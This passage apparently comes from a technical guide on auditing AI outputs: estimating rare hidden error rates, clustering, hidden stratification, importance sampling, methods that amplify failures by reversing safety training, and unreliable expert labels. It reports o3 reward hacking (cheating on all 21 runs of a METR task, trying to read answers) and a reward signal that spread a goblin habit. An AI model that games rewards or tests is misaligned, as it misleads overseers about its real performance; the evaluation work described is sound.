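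Test suites can have the same weakness, because people tend to build them from tasks that a program can score. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, describes how METR added more open-ended tasks to its suite in November 2026. In one, models designed new AI evaluations for METR's researchers to score. The researchers judged none of the designs useful, although models were still improving rapidly on tasks with checkable answers. An audit of only automatically scored tasks would have missed these failures.

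### When outputs come in batches

Specialists may find it more convenient to read whole conversations than 500 outputs from 500 different conversations. If each conversation has ten outputs and concerns a single task, an audit of 50 random conversations also gives 500 gold labels, but those labels carry much less information.

If one tax form in a conversation is wrong, the next one has a 50% chance of being wrong too, compared with 0.1% for an output chosen at random. The intraclass correlation (ICC) measures this clustering as the correlation between the verdicts on two outputs from the same conversation. It is 0 when outputs in the same conversation are no more alike than any others, and 1 when they always have the same verdict. For rare errors, the ICC is close to the chance that a second output in a conversation is wrong when the first one is, so here it is about 0.5.

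Let v be the variance of a single verdict. The sum of m verdicts from one conversation has m variance terms and m × (m − 1) covariance terms, each equal to ICC × v, so

variance of the sum = m × v × (1 + (m − 1) × ICC)

If the m verdicts in a conversation were independent, the variance of their sum would be m × v, where v is the variance of a single verdict. Correlation between the verdicts multiplies that variance by the design effect, 1 + (m − 1) × ICC, where ICC is the intraclass correlation. With ten outputs per conversation and an ICC of 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5, so the 500 gold labels estimate the error rate about as precisely as 500 / 5.5, or 91, independent checks would.

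The estimate is still unbiased, but it varies widely from audit to audit. Only 0.2% of conversations involve tax forms, so an audit of 50 conversations has a 90% chance of including none, compared with 37% for an audit of 500 separate outputs. In most of the remaining audits, one conversation contributes about five hidden errors, so the estimated rate is about 1%, ten times the true rate.

A developer who ignores the batches will also be overconfident. After 500 clean checks, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.6%, but if those checks are equivalent to only 91 independent ones, the bound is about 3.2%. The 3.2% figure depends on the ICC, which can't be estimated from an audit that finds no errors. Counting conversations instead of outputs is safer. If 50 random conversations contain no hidden errors, the developer can be 95% confident that no more than 5.8% of conversations contain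 any. If all conversations have the same length, the hidden error rate among outputs can't exceed the share of conversations with errors, so the same bound applies.

When an audit finds errors, the developer can avoid estimating the ICC by treating each conversation's error rate as one observation and calculating the standard error from those 50 numbers. This works poorly when only one or two conversations contain errors.

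Reading more than one output per conversation can still make sense if most of the cost lies in understanding the context. Suppose a specialist needs 25 minutes to understand a conversation and five more to judge each output. In 250 hours, the specialist can check one output from each of 500 conversations, which is worth 500 independent checks. Two outputs from each of 428 conversations are worth about 571, and ten from each of 200 are worth only about 364. The best number per conversation is

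√( (cost of the context / cost per output) × (1 − ICC) / ICC )

which is √5, or about two, in this example.

The same reasoning applies when a developer runs one test task many times. o3 cheated in all 21 of its runs on Optimize LLM Foundry. Those runs are good evidence that o3 cheats on that task, but they are little more useful than a single run for estimating how often it cheats across many kinds of task.

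### When errors in the cluster do more harm

Counting errors treats them all as equally bad. Suppose the 1,000 wrong tax forms are among the 12,000 hidden errors of the running example, each wrong form costs the user $5,000 in penalties, and each of the other 11,000 errors costs $10 to fix. The tax forms are then 8% of the hidden errors but cause $5 million of the $5.11 million in total harm, or 98%.

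A random audit of 500 outputs would find about six hidden errors, which is enough for a rough estimate of the error rate but not of the harm. In 61% of audits, none of the errors is a tax form, and the estimated harm in those audits averages about $110,000 per million outputs. Each wrong tax form in the sample adds $10 million to the estimate. The estimate is either about 50 times too low or at least about twice too high.

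Checking 15 tax forms gives a far better estimate. If eight are wrong, the exact 95% interval for the share of wrong forms is about 27% to 79%, which puts the cost of the errors between $2.7 million and $7.9 million. If the developer wants to estimate harm, the Neyman allocation should be proportional to each group's size times its standard deviation times the cost of an error in it. With these costs, 83% of the gold labels would go to 0.2% of the outputs.

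*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) gives an early example of this problem. It examines a model that detects 14 conditions in chest X-rays, including pneumothorax, in which air leaks into the space around a lung and can collapse it. The paper measures performance with the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that the model gives a random image with the condition a higher score than a random image without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

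The overall AUC for pneumothorax was 0.87, close to the published figure for the same kind of model. But 80% of the pneumothorax images in the test set showed a chest drain, the tube doctors insert to treat the condition. The AUC was 0.94 on images with a drain and 0.77 on those without. Untreated pneumothorax can kill, while treated cases are usually benign, so the model did worse on the patients who most needed a diagnosis. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues call such unrecognized groups within a dataset hidden stratification.

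They also studied a model that detects hip fractures. It caught 98.1% of 643 fractures, but only 91.1% of the 81 cervical fractures (those across the neck of the thigh bone) and 90.0% of the 38 fractures that a radiologist classed as subtle. These figures imply that it missed about 12 fractures, about seven of them cervical, although cervical fractures made up only 13% of the cases. A hospital that saw only the overall miss rate of 1.9% would not have known to check cervical fractures more carefully.

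### When the cluster grows after the audit

An audit estimates the error rate for the mix of inputs at the time of sampling. Suppose tax forms are 0.2% of traffic when the developer audits in October, and 10% as the filing deadline approaches. If half of the outputs for tax forms are wrong in both periods, the average hidden error rate rises from 0.1% to 5% with no change in the model or the judge. An October audit that found no errors in 500 outputs gave an upper bound of 0.6%, which was correct at the time, but the error rate is now more than eight times that bound.

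The judge's labels can make the model look better as it gets worse. The judge in this example flags 5.0% of outputs, all of them bad. If it flags no tax forms, its flag rate falls to about 4.5% when tax forms reach 10% of traffic. The model appears to have improved, but the true bad rate has risen from 5.1% to 9.5%.

Counting task types every week is better than searching for an explanation after the fact, because someone looking for one can usually find it. Counting needs no gold labels, and an unusual rise in one type is a reason to check some of its outputs. If the developer has already labeled 15 tax forms, they can recalculate the average error rate for the new mix. Tax forms that make up 10% of traffic and have a 50% error rate add 5 percentage points to the average. Without gold labels from the cluster, the developer has no error rate to use in this calculation.

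A similar shift would affect the pneumothorax model. Patients get a chest drain only after someone diagnoses the condition, so a hospital using the model to find new cases would mostly give it images without drains. The model performs worst on pneumothorax cases without drains, which made up a fifth of the pneumothorax cases in the test set but would make up most of the new ones.

A cluster can also spread beyond the inputs where it started. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a harmless case in which ChatGPT's models began mentioning goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. After the launch of GPT-5.1, use of the word "goblin" had risen by 175%, but OpenAI did not find its prevalence especially alarming. A later investigation found that the "Nerdy" personality setting accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, so mentions were about 78 times as common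 per response with the setting as without it.

OpenAI traced the habit to a reward signal meant to encourage the Nerdy style. In 76.2% of the datasets, the signal tended to score answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins higher than other answers to the same problem. The reward applied only under the Nerdy setting, but mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without it. OpenAI explains that later training can spread a rewarded habit, especially when developers reuse the model's outputs as training data. It retired the setting in March 2026, but GPT-5.5, which never had the setting, still mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4. An audit that sampled only Nerdy responses would have found the original cluster but missed the increase in other responses.

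OpenAI could measure all this because counting a word across a week's responses takes almost no work. No single word identifies a wrong tax form, so a developer would need gold labels both inside and outside the cluster to discover that the errors were spreading.

### Finding the failing groups

Sampling more heavily from the group where errors cluster solves many of these problems, but someone has to identify that group first. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tried three ways of doing this, each of which can miss some groups.

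An expert can list the important subgroups in advance and label the test cases accordingly. The weakness on subtle hip fractures was found this way. But the list includes only subgroups the expert has thought of, and new treatments or diseases can make it outdated.

A reviewer can instead look through the model's mistakes for patterns. A radiologist who did this noticed that many of the missed pneumothoraces had no chest drain. The method can reveal groups that nobody expected, but the reviewer has to recognize the pattern and may overlook a rare group. It also requires many known mistakes. Every image in the X-ray dataset was labeled, so the radiologist had plenty of missed cases to review. An audit of 500 outputs with a hidden error rate of 0.1% would find an average of 0.5 errors, too few to show a pattern.

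In the last approach, an algorithm groups similar cases and a person examines the groups with unusually high error rates. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues applied k-means clustering to the model's internal representation of each image. On the pneumothorax images, 17% of the higher-error group had chest drains, compared with 84% of the lower-error group. A person who looked at the two groups would probably have noticed the difference. On a set of bone and joint X-rays, the same method failed to separate the hidden groups. The researchers also considered only clusters of more than 100 images, so a very small group could go unnoticed even if the algorithm isolated it perfectly.

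*Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) finds that these limits persist in medical imaging. It notes that sorting cases by recorded categories can't reveal failures that depend on something missing from the clinical records. Methods that look for unusual inputs detect obvious outliers but struggle with subtle changes in how a hospital takes its images. Clustering a network's internal representations can also miss failures, because training encourages the network to ignore variation that seems irrelevant to its task. If that variation causes the failures, the representations may not separate the failing cases from the rest.

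*Beyond Metadata* (2026) makes a similar point about training methods that try to improve a model's performance on its worst group. Many of these methods require the developer to know the groups or have enough labels to approximate them, but failures often fall outside the recorded categories. The paper proposes a method, CAPRA, to find such groups when the records are incomplete. Its results come from medical images, and text outputs may be easier or harder to sort, but the same problem with recorded categories applies to text. If half the tax forms are wrong, and they make up a tenth of a "finance" category whose other outputs are all correct, then 5% of the finance outputs are wrong. Five checks of the finance category find an error 23% of the time, compared with 97% for five checks of tax forms.

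Searching through many groups also produces false leads. Suppose the developer of the running example divides 1,000 gold labels among 50 groups of 20, and every group has a hidden error rate of 1.2%. In about 70% of such audits, at least one group contains two or more hidden errors, so its apparent rate is 10% or higher. The developer can check that group with 15 new gold labels. Two or more of them will reveal hidden errors only about 1.4% of the time if the group's true rate is 1.2%, but almost always if half of its outputs are bad.

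## Searching for rare failures instead of sampling them

An audit that oversamples some groups can still only choose among outputs the model has already produced. If one output in 10,000 fails, a pool of 10,000 contains about one failure, and no sample from it can contain more. A developer who controls the model can instead change how it generates outputs so that failures become common, measure the new failure rate, and use it to estimate the original one.

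### Reweighting an altered model's outputs

Let p(y) be the probability that the model produces output y, and q(y) the probability that an altered version produces the same output. The original failure rate is the sum of p(y) over all failing outputs. Multiplying and dividing each term by q(y) gives

failure rate = sum over failing outputs of q(y) × ( p(y) / q(y) )

The right side is an average over the altered model's outputs, with each failure counted as p(y)/q(y) and everything else as zero. This is called importance sampling. The weights play the same role as the inverse selection probabilities in a targeted audit. They are easy to compute for a language model, because the model assigns a probability to each token (a word or piece of a word) it writes, and the product of these is the probability of the whole output.

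Suppose a model fails on 1 in 10,000 outputs and an altered version fails on 10%, with every failing output exactly 1,000 times as likely as before. Each failure then has a weight of 0.001. A batch of 1,000 altered outputs contains about 100 failures, so the weights add up to about 0.1, and dividing by 1,000 gives the correct rate of 0.0001. The relative standard error is about 10%, which direct sampling would need about a million outputs to match.

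Real alterations raise some failures more than others, which makes the estimate less precise. With N altered outputs, of which a share r fail, the relative variance is

( (1 − r) + D ) / (N × r)

where D measures how far the mix of failures has shifted. D is zero in the example above. If the original model has two equally common kinds of failure and the altered one produces them in a ratio of 80 to 20, D is 0.56 and the relative standard error rises to 12%. At 99 to 1, it is 50%.

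### Failures the altered model never produces

If the altered model produces only one of the two kinds of failure, the estimate is 0.00005, half the true rate. The problem can't be detected from the batch, which still contains about 100 equally weighted failures and gives a 95% interval of about 0.00004 to 0.00006. Generating more outputs narrows the interval but doesn't correct the estimate.

Importance sampling is unbiased only if the altered model can produce every failing output that the original can. Even then, the estimate can be unreliable if some failures stay as rare as before. Suppose two kinds of failure each occur at a rate of 0.00005, and the alteration makes only the first kind common. About 95% of batches of 1,000 outputs contain no failures of the second kind, so they give an estimate of about half the true rate. In the other 5%, a single failure of the second kind, with a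 weight of 1, raises the estimate to about 0.001, ten times the true rate. An audit that checks only a few confident outputs has the same problem.

### Two starting points

A failure can be rare because few inputs trigger it, or because the same input triggers it only occasionally. Wu and Hilton (2024) studied the first kind in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. For transformers with one, two and four layers, they estimated how often a random input would make a particular token the model's top choice. They ran each model on about 4.3 billion inputs to find the true probabilities, then tested their methods on tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each method was limited to 65,536 runs of the model, too few for most of these events to appear even once under direct sampling.

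One group of methods, importance sampling, searched for inputs that raised the token's score, then reweighted them. The other recorded the model's internal activations on ordinary inputs and extrapolated into the tail of their distribution. Both did better than direct sampling, and importance sampling generally did best. But it fails when the search can't find any input that triggers the event. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) reports that this often happens with the rarest tokens, giving an estimate of zero. The strongest extrapolation method avoids zeros but tends to overestimate. An auditor who worries most about missing a catastrophic failure may prefer the overestimate.

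Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) extrapolated from small tests to large deployments in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, a project led from the AI company Anthropic. They measured each query's elicitation probability, the chance that the model's answer shows the bad behavior. A query that fails once in 10,000 attempts looks safe after one attempt, but its elicitation probability shows that it is riskier than one that fails once in a million.

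Most of the risk comes from the worst queries, so Jones and colleagues forecast how the highest elicitation probability grows with the number of queries. They take the ten highest probabilities in the test, transform each with a double logarithm, −ln(−ln p), and fit a straight line against the logarithm of how rare each value is. Extreme value theory, the mathematics of maximums, suggests that this relationship should be approximately linear in the tail.

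In practice, the exponent of the probability shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. In an invented example, the exponent falls from 6 to 4 in the test, so the factor is two-thirds.

| Queries | Highest elicitation probability | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10⁻⁶ | Test |
| 1,000 | 10⁻⁴ | Test |
| 10,000 | 10⁻²·⁶⁷, or 1 in 460 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 10⁻¹·⁷⁸, or 1 in 60 | Forecast |

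Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances, using two Claude models and their base versions. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across a wider range of test sizes, it was that close 72% of the time. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the values instead of the highest ten.

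The method depends on only ten values. It assumes the test queries come from the same distribution as the real ones, so it cannot forecast the effect of a kind of request the test leaves out. It also needs very small probabilities for individual queries, and measuring these by hand would take thousands of gold labels per query. Jones and colleagues mostly used the probability the model assigned to a specific harmful answer or to a telltale keyword in it.

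### Training a copy of the model to fail

Later methods mostly keep the prompt fixed and estimate how often the model's random choice of words leads to a failure. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, train a copy of the model to produce the failure more often. The developer supplies a yes-or-no test for the event and a separate training signal, because at first nearly every output gets the same test result, which gives training nothing to follow. If the event is the word "Sorceress" appearing in a story, the signal is that word's log-probability averaged over all steps, which training can raise before the word appears.

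At each step, the copy generates 128 outputs, and the training raises the signal while penalizing the copy for departing from the original model's token probabilities. Without the penalty, the copy would learn one easy way to produce the event and neglect the others. The procedure strengthens the penalty when the importance weights become too uneven and weakens it when they are even. After 300 steps, the developer freezes the copy, generates fresh outputs, applies the test and reweights the results.

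Yang and colleagues tried this on 319 events with GPT-2 Small (about 120 million parameters) and a Gemma-2 model (about 2.6 billion). The rarest events had a probability of about one in a billion. The table shows how many outputs each method needed for 95% of its estimates to be within a factor of ten of the truth. The last column is the ratio of direct sampling's compute to the new method's total compute, including training.

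| Event with GPT-2 Small | Probability | Direct sampling | After training | Computing gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "the", "was" and "and", in that order | 1 in 390 | 1,156 outputs | 96 outputs | 0.017 |
| "the", "was" and "village", in any order | 1 in 12,400 | 37,162 | 640 | 0.56 |
| "the", "was" and "village", in that order | 1 in 174,000 | 521,040 | 512 | 7.6 |
| A particular token within 50 tokens | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 100 million | 92 million | 1,103 | 949 |

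A gain below 1 means that direct sampling was more efficient. For the multi-word events, training was worthwhile only when the event was rarer than about one in 10,000. The hidden errors in the running example are far more common, at 1.2%. Accuracy to within a factor of ten is also loose, though it is enough to tell a one-in-a-million risk from a one-in-a-thousand risk.

Yang and colleagues chose these events because they could calculate or measure the true probabilities accurately by other means. The results are strong evidence that the method works when a program can recognize the event and a good training signal exists, but weaker evidence about complex failures in larger models. Even on these events, the gains were smaller for Gemma-2 than for GPT-2 Small. They were also smaller when the words could appear in any order, because the copy had to cover more ways of producing the event. The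 copy could also miss a kind of failure entirely and still produce the even weights that the training aims for.

### Copying the promising drafts

In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) leave the model unchanged and adapt a technique that biophysicists introduced in 1996 to simulate how proteins bind. The program generates many outputs in parallel, pausing every few tokens to group the unfinished drafts by how likely they seem to end in failure. It then copies drafts in the small groups that seem more likely to fail and drops some from the large groups.

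Each draft carries a weight, and the weights add up to 1. Suppose 10 of 1,000 drafts look likely to end in failure, with a total weight of 0.01, and the other 990 have a total weight of 0.99. The program draws 500 drafts from each group, with repeats, and continues them. Each draft from the first group now has a weight of 0.01/500, or 0.00002, and each from the second has 0.00198. The estimated failure rate is the sum of the weights of the failing outputs. Every group keeps its total weight, so poorly chosen groups make the estimate less precise but don't bias it.

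In the main test, a small model trained on children's stories continued a prompt about a strange cabinet, and a classifier scored the result for toxicity. The program first grouped drafts by the model's internal representations, because the opening of a story rarely contains anything toxic, and later grouped them by toxicity score.

A direct sample of about a million stories contained only about 13 toxic ones, a rate of 1.24 in 100,000. Each run of the new method used 14,336 stories. Direct sampling would have found no toxic story in about 84% of runs of that size, but the best version of the new method estimated a rate of zero in only 3%. Its estimates still varied widely, with a standard deviation about 1.5 times the true rate, so it was only about twice as efficient as direct sampling. With random groups, the method was less than a fifth as efficient as direct sampling.

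The gains were also uneven on prompts that tried to make Llama 3.1 8B produce harmful answers. In the three categories that Liu and colleagues highlight, the failure rates were between 0.25% and 3.8%. By the ordinary formula, estimates from directly sampling the same number of outputs (1,024) would have varied more than theirs in the rarest category, but no more in the other two.

The method's main advantage is that the developer can reuse the outputs when the definition of failure changes. Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity threshold after generating their stories, which made the event about 6.6 times as common. The best versions of their method stayed within about 2% of the reference rate. They also tested two methods that alter the model. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) uses one of these, which adjusts the model's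 internal activations to make harmful answers common. Because the altered models had targeted the original, narrower event, the estimates from their outputs were only about 40% of the new rate.

### Reversing safety training

A developer who trains a model to stop making a mistake has a record of what the training changed. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, use that record to bring the mistake back. In their main example, they trained Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model, to compare secret passwords with a function whose running time doesn't depend on the secret. The model fails when it writes an ordinary equality test, because the test's timing can leak information about the secret. A sample of 2,000 outputs typically contains no failures before or after training, so it can't show whether the training helped.

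The first step is to amplify the failure. For each token, the method computes

log-probability before training + α × (log-probability before training − log-probability after training)

and rescales the results so that the probabilities add up to 1. Setting α to −1 gives the trained model and 0 gives the original. Positive values undo the training and keep going in the same direction. If training cut a bad token's probability from 1% to 0.1%, for example, the token's probability is about 9% at α = 1 and about half at α = 2.

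The second step is to choose α. Failures must be common enough to count, but the failure rate must still be growing steadily, because it levels off as it approaches 100%. The program generates 128 outputs at each of several values of α and measures how far the token probabilities have moved from the original model's. That distance tracks the failure rate well enough to choose α without any labels.

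The third step is to estimate the failure rate from 1,024 new outputs at the chosen α. In the password example, α was 4.5 and 124 outputs failed, about 12%. The program then extends a straight line back to the models of interest:

ln(rate at target α) = ln(rate at measured α) + (target α − measured α) × slope

The same failures also give the slope of the log failure rate with respect to α. The failure rate is the total probability of all failing outputs, so this slope is the average rate at which the log-probabilities of the sampled failures change with α. It can be computed from the token probabilities without sampling more outputs. If the slope were 1.6, the failure rate would be about 0.009% for the original model and 0.0018% for the trained one. Extrapolating this far magnifies small errors in the slope. If the true slope were 1.4, the trained model's rate would be three times that estimate.

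Reichherzer and colleagues estimated 41 failure rates, some as low as a few in 100,000, and found that 37 were within a factor of three of direct counts. The researchers also reweighted the same outputs by importance sampling. This worked well for short expressions that could fail in only one way, but it was sometimes far off for longer functions, which could fail in several ways. In one case, direct sampling found 21 failures, a rate of 1.2 in 10,000, but none of those programs appeared among the amplified outputs. The reweighted estimate was 1.3% of the true rate, with a 95% interval that reached only 2% of it, while the straight-line estimate was 131% of the true rate.

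The straight line was not always better. When the amplified outputs contained nearly all of the failing programs, reweighting was usually closer, and once the line gave five times the true rate. In another case, where most of the failing programs were missing, it gave about an eighth. Reichherzer and colleagues could only measure how many failing programs were missing because they had the direct counts. A developer who uses the method to avoid direct sampling won't know which estimate to trust, though a large gap between the two is a warning.

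### When only an expert can recognize the failure

In all of these tests, a program could recognize the failure by finding a word, scoring the text or checking the code. The cheap label can't recognize hidden errors, so the developer needs gold labels or another automatic check, such as a second AI judge.

Suppose a second judge flags one output in 10,000, and a specialist has to confirm each flag. A million ordinary outputs contain about 100 flagged ones. If an altered model makes flagged outputs 1,000 times as common, it produces about 100 in only 1,000 outputs. Either way, the specialist checks 100 outputs, which takes 50 hours at half an hour each. The altered model avoids generating and automatically judging 999,000 outputs, but it saves no expert time.

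Without a recognizer, the specialist would have to check all 1,000 altered outputs. That would take 500 hours, far less than checking a million ordinary outputs. But most of these methods also need verdicts on outputs generated before the final batch. Iterative unalignment applies the event test to all 38,400 training outputs, and gold-labeling those would take almost ten years. A random audit could measure the 1.2% hidden error rate to the same 10% precision with about 8,200 gold labels. Weighted ensemble sampling can form its groups without a recognizer, but its gains are so small that the specialist would have to check nearly as many outputs as with direct sampling.

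ALE could save expert time, because its first two steps need no labels. But it needs two versions of a model in which the failure occurs at different rates. The versions before and after training on cheap labels might be such a pair, since this training can make hidden errors more common. The developer could push the model further in the direction of that training and have specialists check about 1,000 of the resulting outputs. Reichherzer and colleagues amplified failures this way in models they had trained toward insecure code. However, their evidence comes from one model and short pieces of code, so it is uncertain whether the approach would work for subtle errors in long answers.

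An imperfect recognizer can also guide the search while gold labels decide what counts as a failure. Yang and colleagues suggest that for an agent that gains unauthorized permissions and then deletes data, the training signal could be the delete command alone. They explain that too broad a signal wastes some of the final checks on harmless outputs, while too narrow a signal can miss whole kinds of failure. The developer should therefore prefer a recognizer that flags too much over one that flags too little.

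Gold labels can then correct the recognizer's mistakes on the altered outputs. Suppose the second judge flags 100 of 1,000 altered outputs and the specialist confirms 70 of them as hidden errors. The judge missed 30 more among the other 900. If the specialist also checks a random 300 of those 900, about 10 will be hidden errors, each representing three. The estimate is then 70 + 30 = 100 hidden errors in 1,000 altered outputs. Because the alteration made hidden errors 1,000 times as common, dividing by 1,000 gives the correct original rate of 1 in 10,000. The estimate's relative standard error is about 12%, and the 400 gold labels take 200 hours.

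This works only for errors that the alteration makes more common. If another 1 in 10,000 outputs contain an error that the alteration doesn't make more common, the 300 random checks have only a 3% chance of finding one. If they miss it, the estimate is half the true rate, no matter how carefully the specialist labels. Checking all 900 unflagged outputs would raise the chance to about 9%. Ruling out such errors at a rate of 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 random gold labels.

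Errors that depend on the input are even harder to find, because the three recent methods start from prompts that the developer supplies. If there are no tax forms among them, an altered model can make every failure on the supplied prompts common without producing a wrong tax form.

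## When the gold labels are wrong too

The calculations so far assume the specialist is always right, but specialists sometimes fail good outputs and pass bad ones. When hidden errors are rare, most of the errors an audit reports can be good outputs that specialists failed by mistake, even if they seldom make that mistake. If specialists never recognize a certain kind of error, the audit will not count it, however large the sample.

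### Mistakes in each direction

Suppose one output in a thousand is a hidden error, all the others are good, and specialists wrongly fail 1% of good outputs. In 10,000 checks, they find the 10 hidden errors but also fail about 100 good outputs. About 91% of the errors they report are spurious, and the estimated rate is 1.1% instead of 0.1%. In the running example, where hidden errors are 1.2% of outputs, they would report 12 real ones and about 9 spurious ones in a sample of 1,000.

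Wrong passes distort the estimate much less. If the specialists miss 20% of hidden errors and make no other mistakes, they report a rate of 0.08% instead of 0.1%. Both results follow from the earlier formula for the bad rate that a cheap judge will report, with the specialist in the judge's place. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) uses the same formula to convert a limit on the true failure rate into a limit on the rate that an imperfect AI judge reports. For the earlier specialists, who catch every error but have a 1% wrong-failure rate, a true limit of 0.1% becomes a reported limit of about 1.1%. To show that a model with no hidden errors is below that limit, the developer has to distinguish a reported rate of 1.0% from one of 1.1%. An 80% chance of success takes about 66,000 checks, compared with about 3,000 if specialists never err. The developer must also know the wrong-failure rate almost exactly.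 If it were 1.1% instead of 1%, a perfect model would appear to have one hidden error in a thousand.

Checking more outputs doesn't help with errors that specialists always miss. Suppose 4,000 of the 12,000 hidden errors in the running example break a tax rule that none of the specialists know. An audit of 1,000 outputs then gives an estimate of about 0.8%, and an audit of 100,000 gives 0.8% plus or minus 0.06 percentage points, a range that excludes the true 1.2%.

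### How often experts disagree

A wrong-failure rate of 1% is probably optimistic for difficult work. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, asked 45 scientists to rate 2,960 criticisms from human and AI reviews of 82 papers in *Nature* and its sister journals. Of these, 908 criticisms each received ratings from two scientists. The two agreed on whether a criticism was correct 85.8% of the time, but Cohen's kappa was only 0.28. If both scientists rejected criticisms equally often, these figures imply that each rejected about 11%, and that when one rejected a criticism, the other did so only about 36% of the time. Most of the agreement came from criticisms that both accepted.

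Experts may also apply different standards. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three psychiatrists rate 360 AI responses to invented mental health messages on eight five-point scales, after 90 minutes of calibrating their ratings together. Across all the scales, only about 27% of the variance in ratings reflected differences between the responses. Part of the reason may be that the responses were similar in quality, since ratings typically differed from the group average by about half a point. But the psychiatrists disagreed more on responses about suicidal thoughts than on responses about ADHD, where errors usually do less harm.

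One psychiatrist gave 92% of responses a 2 on a scale measuring how clearly a response stated the AI's limits, including 163 of the 170 responses that a colleague gave a 4. In interviews, the stricter psychiatrist wanted an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI and not a professional. The more lenient one was satisfied if the response didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. Averaging their ratings gives a score that matches neither psychiatrist's standard.

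METR had a similar problem with reward hacking. In many runs of one coding task, o3 tried to read answers that it wrongly believed were available. METR counted these runs as hacking, but acknowledges that it is unclear whether trying to read nonexistent answers is cheating. The developer has to settle such questions before the audit, as with code patches that work but are badly written.

### Reviewing every failure again

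The remedy for wrong failures that takes the least work is a second, more careful review of every output that a specialist failed. In the audit of 10,000 outputs, this adds about 110 reviews. If the second reviewer also wrongly fails 1% of good outputs, independently of the first, about one of the 100 spurious errors remains, along with the 10 real ones.

But the second reviewer's mistakes may not be independent of the first's. If an ambiguous instruction caused half of the spurious failures and misleads every reviewer in the same way, 50 of them remain after the second review, and the estimated rate is still six times too high.

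Reviewing only the failures again can't recover errors that the first specialist passed, and it loses real errors that the second reviewer wrongly passes. If the first specialist had passed two of the 10 hidden errors, they would be among about 9,900 passes. A random sample of 500 of those passes would include at least one of the two only about 10% of the time.

Some projects send only disputed items to a more senior expert. Expert evaluators for *NewsBench* (2026), which tests AI news reporting, often disagreed about whether claims were factual, with a Krippendorff's alpha (another measure of agreement beyond chance) of 0.39. For example, they could reasonably differ over how much evidence supports a claim about what "most states" say. Senior experts settled the final labels. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) describes a similar process, where a larger group of experts decides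 cases on which reasonable experts deeply disagree. Settling disputes this way produces consistent labels, but the senior experts never see mistakes that all the original reviewers share.

Second reviews can also miss many errors. Epoch AI had mathematicians review every problem in its FrontierMath benchmark and then commissioned second reviews of a random subsample. These found errors in about one problem in 20. According to *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, a June 2026 update addressed errors in 42% of problems. The two figures may not count the same kinds of error, but if they do, the second reviews caught only about one faulty problem in eight.

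### Several reviewers and a model of their mistakes

A developer can have several specialists label the same outputs independently. If three reviewers each wrongly fail 1% of good outputs, a majority vote leaves about three spurious errors in 10,000 outputs. The vote also catches errors that only one reviewer missed. But it takes 30,000 gold labels, while labeling each output once and rechecking only the failures takes about 10,110.

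The pattern of agreement can also reveal how often each reviewer is wrong, without anyone knowing the truth. If their mistakes are independent, two reviewers' verdicts are correlated only because both respond to whether the output is bad:

covariance of two reviewers' verdicts = r × (1 − r) × J of one reviewer × J of the other

Here r is the true bad rate and J is Youden's J, the catch rate minus the wrong-failure rate. Three reviewers give three such covariances. Their verdicts can combine in eight ways, and the shares of outputs with each combination must add up to 1, so the audit supplies seven independent numbers. The model has seven unknowns, which are the true bad rate and each reviewer's miss rate and wrong-failure rate. If each reviewer is better than chance, the developer can solve for all seven unknowns. With two reviewers, the audit supplies only three numbers for five unknowns.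 Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published the standard method for fitting such models in 1979.

With three reviewers, no numbers are left over to test whether their mistakes are independent. If all three accept a polished wrong answer, the model classifies it as good. Adding a fourth reviewer gives 15 numbers for nine unknowns, which allows a partial test, but it can't detect errors that all four miss. The estimates are also imprecise when errors are rare. If only 10 of the 10,000 outputs are bad, the estimate of each reviewer's miss rate depends on about 10 outputs.

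### Planted errors

To measure how often specialists miss errors, a developer can add outputs with known errors to their queue. If the specialists catch 40 of 50 planted errors, their catch rate is 80%, so if they find 12 hidden errors in the sample, the estimated total is 12 / 0.80, or 15. With only 50 planted errors, the 95% interval for the catch rate is about 66% to 90%, which gives a range of 13 to 18 hidden errors.

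In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) tested how well human reviewers catch errors in an AI judge's scores. Twelve people with teaching experience scored 12 teaching videos, then reviewed the AI's scores for the same videos. The researchers had changed 26 of those scores by at least two points on a five-point scale. The reviewers knew that the AI could be wrong, but not that anyone had altered its scores. They caught 44% of the planted errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the scores that were close to correct. They caught larger errors more often. The researchers kept only errors that reviewers could verify from the video, so reviewers may miss a larger share of natural errors.

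A catch rate applies only to the kind of error planted. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) reports that one AI reviewer caught 53% of the numerical errors planted in astrophysics papers but only 9% of the citation errors. Its overall rate of 41% therefore depends on the mix of planted errors. Detection also generally rose as errors became more blatant.

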